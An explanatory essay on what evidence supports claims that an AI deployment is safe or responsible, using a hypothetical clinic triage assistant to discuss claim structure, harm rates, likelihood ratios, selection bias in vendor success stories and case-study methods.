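# Evidence that an AI deployment is safe or responsible

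## What a claim of safe or responsible AI use asserts

Companies that deploy AI systems in hospitals, banks, call centres and cars often describe the result as safe, ethical or responsible, and support this with customer success stories, test scores, audits, incident counts and data from daily use. How far such evidence supports the description depends on what the company is claiming, and a sentence like "our AI deployment is safe" leaves most of that unspecified. A deployment is a particular AI system used by particular people for a purpose, together with its surrounding software, rules and staff. The same underlying model can be part of thousands of deployments and perform well in some and badly in others.

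In a hypothetical case, a company supplies 1,000 clinics with a triage assistant, a chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms and recommends that they rest at home, book an appointment, come in that day or call an ambulance. Previously, patients phoned a nurse, who made the same decision. The assistant now handles one million conversations a year. The company writes on its website, "It is safe."

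### The parts of the claim

To test those three words, a reader has to specify the object the company means, the property it claims that object has, the conditions of use, the period covered, and the amount of harm that counts as acceptable.

A claim of safety could be about the language model underneath the assistant, the assistant as the clinics run it, or the company and everything it makes. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes traditional safety engineering as "downstream" work, in which engineers judge a system in its context of use. For a self-driving car, that context includes roads, speed limits and weather. Research on the most advanced models is typically "upstream" and addresses questions that aren't specific to one application, such as whether a model can evade human control or will explain how to make a bomb. A clinic can learn little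 from good upstream results about whether the assistant is safe for patients with chest pain.

The property being claimed also needs to be defined carefully. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), guidance from the US standards agency, lists safety as one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, along with security, privacy, fairness and others that can conflict. "Ethical" could refer to any of them. Even a claim limited to safety needs to specify which harms count. According to Duke-Margolis (2026), a health policy institute, medicine usually defines patient harm as unintended physical or emotional injury, caused or worsened by care, that leads to extra monitoring, treatment, a hospital stay or death. Omissions count as well as actions, which matters for triage, where the typical disaster is an assistant advising a patient with a heart attack to rest.

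Conditions and period are easy to forget because people leave them out in everyday speech. The definition of "safe" that NIST adopts includes the phrase "under defined conditions", and its definition of reliability includes a time interval. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other AI systems that act physically, ties every claim of trustworthiness to one configuration, one range of tasks, one environment and one body of evidence. The period matters more for AI than for older machinery. Engineers freeze aircraft software after certification, whereas a clinic's AI assistant may run on another firm's model, which that firm can update without telling anyone. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists such updates as one reason evidence about AI systems becomes outdated.

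A safety claim also needs a threshold for how much harm is tolerable. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, call a score descriptive (a model refuses 94% of the harmful prompts in a test) and a verdict such as "safe enough" normative. To get from a score to a verdict, someone has to set the threshold, and NIST leaves that to human judgment. The FDA (2012), which regulates medical devices in the United States, set it by comparing benefits with risks. Under its standard, there is reasonable assurance that a device is safe when its probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks, for its intended uses and with adequate warnings. Specialists are often vaguer. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* reviews 112 studies and finds that "no worse than" claims frequently name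 a comparator without establishing how safe it was or how many failures anyone would accept.

### Three forms of claim

Statements about safety also differ in how much they commit the company to. An existence claim is that something happened at least once, such as the assistant spotting a stroke that the patient took for a migraine. One well-documented conversation proves it. It is hard to refute, because a critic must either discredit the particular story or search all million conversations and find no such case. But it commits the company to little, since it would still be true if the assistant helped one patient and injured a thousand.

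A rate claim is a claim that harm occurs less often than some limit, say one serious case in 100,000 conversations, which is ten a year across the clinics. No single case can refute it. Eleven cases in a year would not refute it either, because the count varies by chance. If the true rate is exactly at the limit and cases occur independently, there will be eleven or more in about 42% of years. There will be sixteen or more in only about 5%, so a count of sixteen would be a conventional ground for rejecting the claim. To reject it on that ground, a critic needs a complete count of the harm and the number of conversations in which it could have occurred.

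The zero-harm claim is that no serious harm will occur. One verified case refutes it, but a clean record can't prove it because the claim also covers the future. Taken literally, it is very hard to meet. An assistant that causes serious harm once in 100,000 conversations has about one chance in 22,000 of completing a million conversations without a case. For a 95% chance of doing so, the rate would have to be near one in 20 million.

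Companies publish claims of this form about the past. Hippocratic AI, whose AI agents talk to patients, reports on its web page *Safest Clinical Voice AI for Healthcare* that it has had more than 323 million patient interactions and zero incidents of harm since inception. A single case of harm would refute this, but someone would have to discover the case and connect it to the conversation. If a patient follows bad advice, stays home and dies, the log may show only an ordinary, polite exchange. "We know of no harm" is therefore a weaker claim than "no harm occurred", and how much weaker depends on how hard the company looked.

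Under the FDA rule, isolated case reports cannot show that a device is safe, though they may help to identify a device whose safety is questionable. The same logic applies to the clinics. One case of harm disproves a zero-harm claim, but one good outcome proves only an existence claim. A company misleads readers when it lets them take an existence claim as a claim about a rate.

### Safety and responsibility

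A claim that an AI deployment is safe means that it causes no more than an acceptable amount of harm under stated conditions. A claim that it is responsible means that the company took proper care in building, releasing, monitoring and correcting the system. Either claim can be true when the other is false.

Suppose the company released the assistant after a weekend of informal trials, kept no records and gave the clinics no way to report errors. The model happens to be good, and three patients come to serious harm that year, against a limit of ten. The deployment met its safety threshold, but the company behaved recklessly. Now suppose the company ran careful trials, had nurses review doubtful cases and checked outcomes every week. A new infection spreads whose early signs look like a cold, and forty patients come to serious harm before anyone understands the pattern. The company withdraws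 the assistant within a day of finding out. It may well have acted responsibly, even though the deployment did not meet its safety threshold.

Claims about outcomes need counts of harm, while claims about conduct need records of who knew what, when, and what they did about it. NTIA's *AI System Evaluations* (2024), from a US agency that advises on technology policy, makes the same distinction in recommending that audits be able, at the very least, to validate claims about a system's performance and limitations as well as claims about governance controls. NIST counts responsible design and deployment among the things that make operation safer. This is plausible, and it makes good conduct some evidence of good outcomes, though weak evidence where nobody has measured the outcomes.

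### Why a result about a model does not carry over to a deployment

A common way to overstate a claim is to examine a part of something, or a simplified version of it, and draw a conclusion about the whole. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes independent scrutiny of the leading AI developers, calls this an abstraction error. The findings about the part can still be correct. The paper describes four ways the error occurs when the subject is a whole company, and all four have counterparts in the clinics.

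Portfolio blindness means examining only the most visible or best-behaved system. The company might test its English-language assistant thoroughly while eighty clinics use an untested, cheaper Spanish version. Configuration drift occurs when the live set-up diverges from the tested one, perhaps because an engineer relaxed a filter or changed the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. Safety can also fail to compose, which means that components that each work as intended are unsafe together. For example, the assistant flags doubtful cases for a nurse, and the nurses come to treat the absence of a flag as an all-clear. The last way, boundary mismatch, is a security problem in which a company protects its public product well but neglects its internal systems. The patient chat might be well guarded while clinic staff share one password for the server that holds the triage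 rules.

*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) writes deployed behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model, S is the software and instructions around it, and C is the context (the users, the task and the oversight). Two clinical tools could have an identical M and still behave differently. One might pass a question about a drug interaction straight to the model and return the first answer, while the other makes the model ask about history, medication and allergies before it answers. No test of M alone can tell these tools apart. A company also can't assume that good surrounding software works with every model. Across 180 transcripts from three leading models, one model's score for helping users check its answers rose to the maximum when instructions were added, while another's did not change with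 the same instructions.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the gap can be in triage between models working alone and people using them. Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, and 1,298 people in the UK were randomly assigned to work through them with one of three language models or with whatever they would normally use at home (the control group). Given the full text, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group did better than they did. The models alone chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time, while their users did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

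The losses came at several points. In 16 of 30 conversations examined closely, the patient's first message left out information the model needed. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of conversations, but many users then left it out of their answers. Two users described nearly the same symptoms of a brain haemorrhage, but one was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which are all old now, so these percentages can't be assumed to hold for current assistants. The finding about test methods is harder to dismiss. Scores on medical exam questions about the same conditions were largely uncorrelated with how people fared, and tests with simulated patients predicted this little better.

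Narayanan and Kapoor go further in *AI safety is not a model property*, arguing that, with few exceptions, nobody can even pose a safety question without specifying a context. Their main concern is misuse. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the link in it leads to a fraudulent site. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objects that some safety measures do belong in the model and that the skill lies in choosing the right level for each. The dispute is mostly about where to intervene, so one can side with the reply and still deny that a model's score establishes a deployment's rate of harm. Model results are still useful as warnings. If a model fails to recommend an ambulance even when given a complete description of a stroke, the clinics should expect trouble unless something else in the system catches the mistake.

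### A clinic claim that evidence could refute

With the parts filled in, "it is safe" might become:

> When adults with new symptoms use the current version of the assistant in the 1,000 clinics, with a nurse on duty to review doubtful cases, it contributes to serious harm in at most 1 of every 100,000 conversations during its first full year there. It also contributes to serious harm no more often than the nurse telephone line did.

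The claim needs to define serious harm, and a workable definition would be death, permanent injury or an unplanned hospital stay within 30 days, where two independent doctors judge that correct advice would probably have prevented it. After any change of version, the claim is no longer valid until someone repeats the work.

The figure of 1 in 100,000 is a choice, and patients or regulators might reject it. The rewritten claim also sets two tests, the limit and a comparison with the telephone line, and an assistant can pass one while failing the other. If the telephone line led to four serious cases per million calls, an assistant that led to eight per million conversations would meet the limit but leave patients worse off. An assistant that led to fifteen would exceed the limit but be a large improvement on a line that led to thirty. The limit is also an average, so ten cases in a million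 conversations nationwide would meet it even if all ten occurred in one clinic with 1,000 conversations, where the rate would be 1 in 100. A careful buyer would therefore ask for a limit per clinic too. The claim does not cover children, privacy or the company's other products.

### Exposure, baseline, likelihood ratio and source

Exposure is the amount of use in which harm could have occurred, the denominator of a harm rate. Ten missed emergencies in a million conversations is a rate of 1 in 100,000. But if only 20,000 of those conversations involved a possible emergency, the exposure is 20,000 and the rate is 1 in 2,000.

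The baseline is what would have happened without the AI system, or with the practice it replaced; for the clinics, that is the nurse on the telephone. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, publishes a claim with both elements. It reports that over about 271 million miles in five areas through June 2026, its taxis had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death (55 fewer) than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. Those figures imply roughly 58 expected crashes and 3 actual ones, so readers can also see how few crashes the claim is based on.

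A likelihood ratio measures how much a piece of evidence should move an opinion. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false:

LR = P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false)

Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. Suppose the clinic assistant's true rate of serious harm is either 1 in 100,000, as claimed, or 1 in 10,000. Reviewers pick 30,000 conversations at random, trace every patient and find no serious harm. The chance of that result is 74% at the lower rate and 5% at the higher rate, so the ratio is about 15, and a reader who began at even odds should now favour the claim by about 15 to 1. With a million conversations to choose from, the company could almost certainly find one grateful patient at either rate, so that patient's story has a ratio close to 1 and would barely change the reader's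 odds.

The probabilities in that calculation depend on who produced the evidence. First-party evidence comes from the company, as when the triage firm reviews its own logs. Third-party evidence comes from an independent body, such as a university that follows up the same patients. Brundage and colleagues see a trade-off, because companies know their own systems but have a stake in the result, while independent auditors often lack the access they need. Their proposed assurance levels for audits grade, among other things, how much an auditor still has to take on the company's word. If the firm would have published its log review only when the result was good, a good published result is nearly as probable for a dangerous assistant as for a safe one, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

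## How companies' published success stories are selected

A case study is a detailed account of one deployment. Companies that sell AI systems often publish many of them on one web page, with customers' names and a few striking figures. Such a page is a showcase, a set of case studies chosen and published by a party that gains if they are favourable. A showcase can mislead even if every story in it is true, because of selection bias, the error that arises when the cases people see differ systematically from the cases that exist.

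The size of that error depends on the steps that narrow a company's full set of deployments to those on the published page. Companies rarely describe these steps in public, so the clinic example below illustrates them with invented numbers. A real list follows.

### From 1,000 clinics to a page of thirty

Suppose the company wants thirty success stories, and its triage assistant is much worse than it claims. Only 800 of the 1,000 clinics are "clean", meaning the assistant contributed to no serious harm there during the year. The other 200 each had at least one serious case, so there were at least 200 cases against a limit of ten.

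The company starts with its current customers, which excludes the 100 clinics that have cancelled by the end of the year. Of those, 70 had a serious case, so this first step removes the worst experiences, along with a few clinics that left for ordinary reasons such as price. The original 1,000 also didn't include clinics that tried the assistant for a month and never signed a contract.

Next, the company asks the remaining 900 clinics for permission to name them. A clinic without a serious case has little to lose and may enjoy the publicity, but if a clinic has a death under investigation, its lawyer will advise against agreeing. Suppose one in five clinics without a serious case agree, compared with one in ten of the others. When a clinic with a serious case does agree, it is often because nobody there has connected the harm to the assistant.

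Then the marketing staff look for a figure worth printing. Waiting times and calls per nurse come straight out of the software's logs within weeks. Serious harm takes longer and costs more to measure, and the result can only embarrass the company. So the page will be about waiting times. This step hardly changes the mix of clinics, but it removes the information about harm from those that stay. It also lets every clinic use a different yardstick, and almost any clinic has improved on something. (Picking the best of many test results has the same effect.)

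Finally, the company drafts the text, and the clinic's press office and both sides' lawyers edit it. They would first cut a sentence like "our nurses caught two strokes that the assistant had missed," although it would be the most useful one on the page for other clinics. The company also drops any remaining clinic that someone there knows had serious cases.

| Stage | Clean clinics | Clinics with serious harm | Share clean |
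|---|---|---|---|
| All clinics | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| Still using the assistant | 770 | 130 | 86% |
| Willing to be named | 154 | 13 | 92% |
| With a good figure to print | 55 | 5 | 92% |
| On the page | 30 | 0 | 100% |

In this example, an assistant that did serious harm in a fifth of its clinics ends up with a page showing only successes, although nobody lied. Most of the decisions behind the page were ordinary commercial ones, and several had nothing to do with safety.

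### Google Cloud's customer list

Google Cloud, which sells computing and AI services to other organisations, publishes customer success stories in *1,302 real-world gen AI use cases from the world's leading organizations* (Renner and Chaban, 2024). The list began with 101 entries in April 2024 and had grown to 1,302 by April 2026. Most entries describe one customer in one to three sentences. Renner is Google Cloud's president of global revenue, so the list comes from the company's sales side.

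The healthcare and life sciences section is the closest to the clinic example and small enough to count by hand. None of its 115 entries describes a harm or a failed project. Two include an accuracy figure, from which a reader could work out an error rate. The figures are 99% for an Indian hospital group's pharmacy app and 97% for software that checks product photographs for a Brazilian pharmacy federation's marketing campaigns. About two dozen entries have some kind of before-and-after comparison, nearly always of time or cost, but no entry has a control group. The only clinical comparison is from Gleamer, a French radiology company, with a 30% improvement in detecting lesions.

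Individual entries report some measures and leave out others. The entry for Sami Saúde, a Brazilian healthcare company, gives a figure for productivity (up 13%) but none for its "more accurate diagnoses". The entry for Hospital de Amor, which uses AI to look for early lung cancer in X-rays, is more specific. It reports that the project analysed over 30,000 images and found 68 cases that needed a closer look. But it omits two numbers a doctor would want in order to judge whether this is safe: how many of the 68 people had cancer, and how many of the others had cancer that was missed.

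At least part of the text was probably the customers' own publicity. The entry for Infinitus, a healthcare communications company, switches halfway through to "our AI agents". The entry for Northwell Health, a hospital group, has no results and includes the phrase "Join us to examine", as if it came from a conference programme.

The list also doesn't show how projects end. In April 2024, Tharp wrote in *How 7 businesses are putting Google Cloud's AI innovations to work* that the drug company Bayer "is building" a radiology platform and that IHG, a hotel group, "is building" a chatbot for planning holidays. Two years later, both entries still use the words "is building". The work may be continuing, or the companies may have finished or abandoned it without anyone updating the page. An earlier edition, covered in Neowin's *Google shares a massive list of 1,000+ generative AI use cases*, had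 1,001 entries. The 2026 edition has 1,302, and Google marks exactly 301 of them as new, so it seems that no entry was removed in between, although some of the original thousand or so projects must surely have ended.

Renner and Chaban write that the growth of the list "proves we are now firmly in the era of the agentic enterprise". That is a claim about adoption, and they don't claim that these deployments are safe. The list is decent evidence of adoption, since hundreds of named organisations would be hard to invent, although nine of them appear more than once in the health section alone and several entries describe pilots, tests or plans. It is close to worthless as evidence about harm. The zero in the count is neither reassuring nor sinister, because a sales department would leave failures off the page whether or not there were any.

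### Thirty clinics at random, or thirty by choice

The likelihood ratio quantifies this. Suppose a buyer is choosing between two hypotheses about the triage assistant. The first is that 99% of clinics are clean, which is roughly what the company's limit of ten serious cases a year implies if each case falls in a different clinic. The second is that 80% are clean, as in the table.

An independent doctor draws thirty clinics at random, traces the patients and finds that all thirty are clean. Treating the draws as independent, which is near enough for thirty out of 1,000, the probability of this result is 0.99^30, or 74%, under the good hypothesis and 0.80^30, or about 0.12%, under the bad one. The ratio is

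(0.99 / 0.80)^30 ≈ 600.

A buyer who first thought the bad hypothesis was ten times as likely as the good one should now favour the good one by about 60 to 1.

Now suppose the company picks the thirty clinics. If 99% of its 1,000 clinics are clean, it has 990 to choose from, and if 80% are, it has 800. It can easily find thirty clean clinics in either case, so the ratio is about 1, as it was for the single grateful patient. The buyer learns that at least thirty clinics were clean, which only rules out a clean rate below 3%.

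Lengthening a list of clinics chosen by the company adds little evidence until the company starts to run out of good ones, which under the bad hypothesis happens only after 800. Until then the ratio stays near 1, whereas each further clean clinic in a random sample multiplies it by 1.24. A showcase of 950 clean clinics out of a known 1,000 would therefore be strong evidence, and so would a list of all 1,000 that included the bad ones. To use either, a reader needs the total number of deployments, which Google's page doesn't include.

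A company might object that it doesn't hand-pick its stories and simply takes whichever customers volunteer. That does less for the evidence than one might hope. Let *p* be the share of clean clinics and *w* the willingness of a harmed clinic to be named, relative to a clean one. Among the volunteers, the share of clean clinics is

p / (p + (1 − p)w).

If harmed clinics are half as willing as other clinics to volunteer, thirty clean clinics drawn at random from the volunteers give a likelihood ratio of about 29, compared with 600 for a draw from all clinics. If they are a tenth as willing, the ratio is about 2. A random draw from volunteers can therefore be nearly as uninformative as a hand-picked page of success stories, and the company may not know that its volunteers are unusual.

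### How risky practices come to look beneficial

The chosen stories in that calculation were uninformative, but selected stories can also mislead. *Vicarious Learning, Under-Sampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (Denrell, 2003) explains how. Managers learn from the organisations they can observe, which are mostly survivors, and books and the business press over-represent the successful ones. A risky practice leads some organisations to do very well and others very badly. Once the failures have disappeared, the remaining users of the risky practice look better than the cautious organisations, even if the practice made no difference on average across all who tried it.

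Suppose 500 clinics have a nurse review every doubtful case, and each saves £50,000 a year. Another 500 let the assistant decide alone. Half of these save £150,000 each, and the other half end up £50,000 worse off because of complaints and compensation. Both groups save £50,000 per clinic on average. But the clinics that lost money cancel, and among those that remain, the ones without a nurse save three times as much as the ones with a nurse. If the company publishes the thirty biggest savings, all of them will come from clinics that removed the nurse, and a manager who reads the page for advice would learn to remove the main safeguard.

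The strength of this effect in a given showcase depends on how many failures drop out and how much riskier the bold practice was. Denrell was writing about management in general, and the argument shows that the effect is possible, but someone would have to measure it in each case. Krakovsky (2004), an article on this research, reports Denrell's observation that people call a decision visionary when it turns out well and reckless when it turns out badly, so even a complete set of cases may not correct the error. The article also reports that Denrell asked some experts on "best practices" whether they had studied failures too, and they said they hadn't because they were interested in success.

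### Readers who know about the bias

*Success stories cause false beliefs about success* (Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people can discount selected success stories, as buyers reading a sales page would need to. Online workers bet on whether a college graduate or a college dropout was more likely to found a "unicorn", a start-up worth over a billion dollars.

Before betting, one group saw five unicorns with founders who had graduated, another saw five with founders who had dropped out, and a third saw no examples. Both lists contained the same five companies. Each company, such as Spotify, had at least one founder who had graduated and one who had dropped out, so the researchers could vary the founders' education without changing the companies.

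They also made the bias obvious. They told participants that many unicorns had founders of the opposite kind, and asked questions to confirm that participants understood this and knew how the examples had been picked. Participants also had to acknowledge that the bet concerned two new founders from a representative database. A winning bet paid a dollar, twice the fee for taking part. The main analysis excluded anyone who failed these checks, leaving 1,317 of the 1,650 participants.

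Of the people shown examples of graduates, 87% bet on the graduate, compared with 32% of those shown dropouts and 47% of those shown no examples. In the first group, 85% said they were at least fairly confident in their bet, as did 78% of the second. Many also gave a causal explanation that they hadn't been shown, for instance that graduating takes persistence or that dropouts are more creative.

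Results from online workers betting a dollar on start-ups may not apply to a health service buying software, where more money is at stake and a committee scrutinizes the decision. A forced choice between two options may also make a modest change of opinion look large, though the confidence ratings suggest that many of the changes weren't modest. But Lifchits and colleagues used only lists of names, and a real showcase could be more persuasive because it has photographs, quotations and a story, so it isn't safe to assume that buyers are unaffected.

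The same paper distinguishes two kinds of selection in success stories. Writers choose cases by outcome, leaving out failures, and choose which feature to credit for the success. A vendor does both when it picks thirty satisfied clinics and credits the assistant, though those clinics might also have hired more nurses that year.

Still, a sample that contains only successes isn't always useless. The paper's appendix uses Bayes' theorem to work out when a reader can learn from one. Write S for success and F for some feature, and then

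P(S | F) > P(S | not F) exactly when P(F | S) > P(F).

A feature is associated with success if it is more common among the successes than in the whole population. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 clinics have a nurse on site at night, including 360 of the 800 clean clinics. Night nurses are then associated with safety, because 45% of clean clinics have one, compared with 40% of all clinics. Equivalently, 90% of the clinics with a night nurse are clean, compared with 73% of the rest. This calculation needs a representative sample of clean clinics and the figure for all clinics, and a showcase supplies neither. The vendor could find thirty clean clinics with a night nurse or thirty without, so a reader can infer only that some such clinics exist.

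### Antidepressant trials, where a registry exposed the gap

Usually nobody can tell how exaggerated a set of published successes is, because nobody has all the results. Drug trials in the United States are an exception. A company must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use to support an application to sell a drug, and must specify in advance how it will collect and analyse the data. It must then report the results using those methods and submit the raw data, which the FDA's statisticians check. But companies and researchers can choose whether to publish the results in a journal.

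In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, with journal articles on the same trials. They searched for the matching articles and wrote to the manufacturers when they couldn't find one.

| FDA's judgment of the trial | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
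|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 11 | 3 | 22 |

Of the 51 trials published in journals, 48 (94%) were presented as positive. In the FDA's files, only 51% of the trials were positive. Eleven of the published trials had no significant result on the outcome their researchers had named beforehand. The articles highlighted a different, favourable result instead, and nine of the eleven omitted the original outcome.

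The drugs' benefit also looked larger in the journals. Turner and colleagues measured the difference between the drug and placebo groups in standard deviations. It was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data, an inflation of about a third. For individual drugs, the inflation ranged from 11% to 69%. In this case, selection exaggerated a real effect. The researchers could not determine whether authors and sponsors had withheld the bad results or editors had rejected them.

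Because the full set of trials is known, it is possible to calculate how strongly a published success indicated a positive trial. A positive article appeared for 37 of the 38 positive trials and 11 of the 36 others, so it was about 3 times as likely to appear if the trial was positive. That is stronger evidence than a showcase provides, but weak for a randomised trial. Non-publication was more informative. It was about 23 times as likely for the disappointing trials, 22 of which went unpublished, as for the positive ones, of which only 1 did. But readers can only notice unpublished trials if they have a list of all the trials that took place. Readers of Google's page have no equivalent list, so they cannot tell which customers are missing from it.

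Registration may also improve how companies report trials. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison with 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Since the earlier set of drugs, new rules had begun to require public registration of trials and reporting of results. The gap between the benefit shown in the journals and in the FDA's files had halved, from 0.10 to 0.05. All 15 positive trials had been published as positive, and 7 of the 15 negative trials had been published as negative. The newer trials were also about three times as large, and large trials are harder to leave unpublished, so the rules may not explain all of the improvement.

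### The reply that showcases only inspire or instruct

A company could fairly answer that its page was never meant to record failures as well as successes. Renner and Chaban hope that their list will "spark inspiration", and Google described it in an April 2025 post as a window into what is possible. Google Cloud also offers 101 designs for such systems in a technical companion, which it calls "illustrative starting points". Lifchits and colleagues consider a similar defence of business bestsellers, that readers may treat them as fables and find something to think about.

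Choosing examples deliberately works better than drawing them at random when readers want to know whether something is possible or how someone built it. A random draw could turn up many nearly identical chatbots and miss the one unusual project worth copying. The British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) limits its *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* to this use. The portfolio contains case studies of methods for checking AI systems, such as bias audits, performance tests and certification. The department says that the aim is to show the range of options, and warns that inclusion "does not represent a government endorsement of the technique or the organisation". *From principles to practice* (2023), the launch announcement by CDEI, the government unit behind the portfolio, explains that companies had told the unit's researchers they wanted to check their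 systems but often didn't know what techniques existed. A set of varied examples is a sensible way to show them.

The portfolio isn't free of selection bias, since organisations submit their own cases and have little reason to submit an audit that went badly. Nobody should use it to estimate how often bias audits succeed. The disclaimer makes the publisher's position honest, but it may not protect the reader very well. The participants in the unicorn experiment had acknowledged a much blunter warning minutes before they bet. (The experiment had no group without warnings, so it can't tell us how much worse they would have done.)

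The reply fails once a decision depends on how often something works. A developer connecting a chatbot to an appointment system can use a published design whatever happened to the other customers, but a clinic deciding whether to let the assistant advise patients with chest pain needs to know what happened to them. Using a success story for instruction can raise the same problem unnoticed, because a manager who copies a practice from the story is assuming that it helped, which is the inference Denrell warned about. When a salesperson pastes the thirty clinics into a bid under the heading "Proven safe", the company is no longer offering inspiration but making a claim about a rate.

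## What a case study can show, and how to choose cases

A study of thirty clinics picked by the vendor can't establish how often the triage assistant harms patients, but evaluators can still learn a good deal by studying a single clinic properly.

Suppose a 58-year-old man tells the assistant that he has indigestion and is sweating. The assistant advises him to rest but flags the conversation for a nurse to review. The man dies that night of a heart attack. An investigator spends a week with the logs and the staff and finds that the nurse was on duty and read the flag, but fifty minutes late. The software listed flagged conversations in order of arrival, and eleven minor complaints were ahead of his.

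This case proves that the assistant can miss a heart attack with every safeguard switched on. It refutes the claim that a nurse always catches doubtful cases in time. It also shows how the safeguard failed, in enough detail for an engineer to sort the queue by urgency the next day. And it suggests measuring the delay between a flag and a nurse reading it, which is in the logs of all 1,000 clinics but which nobody had checked. But the investigator still doesn't know how often such deaths happen.

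### One failure against many successes

*Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) defends the single case with the philosopher Karl Popper's example that one black swan refutes the statement that all swans are white. Flyvbjerg thinks case studies are good at finding black swans, because things that look white from a distance often turn out to be black. When he studied city planning in Aalborg, Denmark, he found that business leaders and city officials had formed a secret council that in effect made the important planning decisions in place of the elected council.

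Sarmiento, Whelan and Sprenger (2018), in *Case Studies and Popperian Falsification*, add that a counterexample can refute only a claim about every case. The death does not refute the claim that "a nurse nearly always catches it".

One dangerous conversation is much stronger evidence about whether an assistant ever gives dangerous advice than one safe conversation. A safe conversation is certain if the assistant never gives dangerous advice, and has a probability of 0.9999 if it does so once in 10,000 conversations. Each safe conversation therefore multiplies the odds in favour of "never" over "once in 10,000" by a likelihood ratio of about 1.0001. Doubling those odds takes roughly 6,900 safe conversations in a row, while a single dangerous one reduces them to zero.

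That holds only if the failure is genuine, so someone has to establish that the advice was wrong and contributed to the death. A company may also answer a counterexample by narrowing the claim, for instance to clinics that sort their queues by urgency. This is fair if the original claim included that condition, but if the company adds it afterwards, it has made a new, narrower claim that needs its own evidence.

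### Choosing a case for what it can teach

Researchers can deliberately look for cases that are more informative than others. Flyvbjerg calls a case "critical" if it has strategic importance to the question. His example is an occupational medicine clinic that wanted to know whether organic solvents damage workers' brains. The clinic chose a workplace that had met all the safety regulations on cleanliness and air quality. If its workers had brain damage, workers at less careful firms probably had it too.

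The same reasoning applies to a triage assistant. If it fails at the best-staffed clinic in the country, other clinics have reason to worry, but if it succeeds there, they learn little about how it would do for them. Success at a rural clinic with elderly patients and no night nurse would be encouraging for everyone, while failure there might only reflect the difficult conditions. Vendors' pages tend to feature well-run, enthusiastic customers, whose success is the least informative.

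The weak point is judging which site is easy and which is hard. Flyvbjerg got this wrong. He chose Aalborg because rational planning was unusually strong there, so if powerful interests could override it in Aalborg, they could probably do so anywhere in Denmark. Halfway through, he found that the local Chamber of Industry and Commerce was also much stronger than its counterparts elsewhere, so the inference no longer held. The rural clinic might similarly have a safeguard that city clinics lack and that doesn't appear in any log. Perhaps its patients all know the doctor and ring her at home when they are worried.

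Another option is to take three or four cases that differ sharply in one respect, such as size or budget, and see what effect that has. None of these methods can show how common a problem is, and Flyvbjerg agrees that large samples are essential for that.

### What goes wrong when the outcome decides

The critical cases above were chosen for their conditions. Choosing cases for their results is much riskier, as *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) demonstrates with an example from political science. Many scholars had tried to explain why a few developing countries grew so fast by studying Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments had tightly controlled trade unions, so the scholars concluded that repressing labour helps growth.

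Geddes scored a much wider set of developing countries on labour repression, from 1 (free unions and legal strikes) to 4 (unions banned or wholly controlled by the state, or severe violence against workers), and compared the scores with growth from 1960 to 1982. Differences in repression accounted for only 7% of the variation in growth, and more repressive countries tended to grow slightly more slowly. Slow-growing countries had repressed their workers just as often as fast-growing ones. Geddes notes that such a simple test can't prove the theory false. It does show that the five successes were no evidence for it. Krakovsky makes the same point with the example that all successful executives brush their teeth, which doesn't show that brushing leads to success.

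Researchers can also select cases by outcome without intending to. Within East Asia alone, repression appeared to account for 56% of the variation in growth. But East Asian countries grew unusually fast on average, so choosing cases by region amounted to choosing them by growth. A company that studies only its longest-standing customers does something similar, because unhappy customers leave.

The date a case study ends matters too. The economist Albert Hirschman argued from Chile's history that rival groups would eventually learn that inflation was futile. His figures stopped in 1961, after inflation had fallen from 33% in 1959 to 5% and then risen to 10%. Geddes extended the series to 1972 and found no sign of this learning, and hyperinflation followed. A case study of a clinic has the same weakness if it ends just before the flu season.

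Geddes still considers studies of successes ideal for working out in detail how something comes about and for suggesting causes, but researchers can't use them to test the resulting theories.

### The Stanford study of 51 deployments

Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson (2026), in *The Enterprise AI Playbook*, studied 51 AI deployments at 41 organisations in seven countries. Their work is more serious than a vendor's showcase, and they acknowledge in the subtitle, "Lessons from 51 Successful Deployments", that they studied only successes. To qualify, a system had to be live, in regular use for at least three months, extendable to other teams or sites, and credited with a quantified benefit. The researchers interviewed executives and project leaders for at least an hour per company and also drew on internal documents. They don't explain how they found the companies, how many they considered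 or how many declined.

The researchers asked about false starts and abandoned pilots in every interview, and 61% of the deployments had followed at least one failed attempt. But the sample included only organisations that eventually succeeded, so a company that tried AI once, lost money and gave up could not appear in it. The researchers acknowledge this bias and don't claim to know how common success is.

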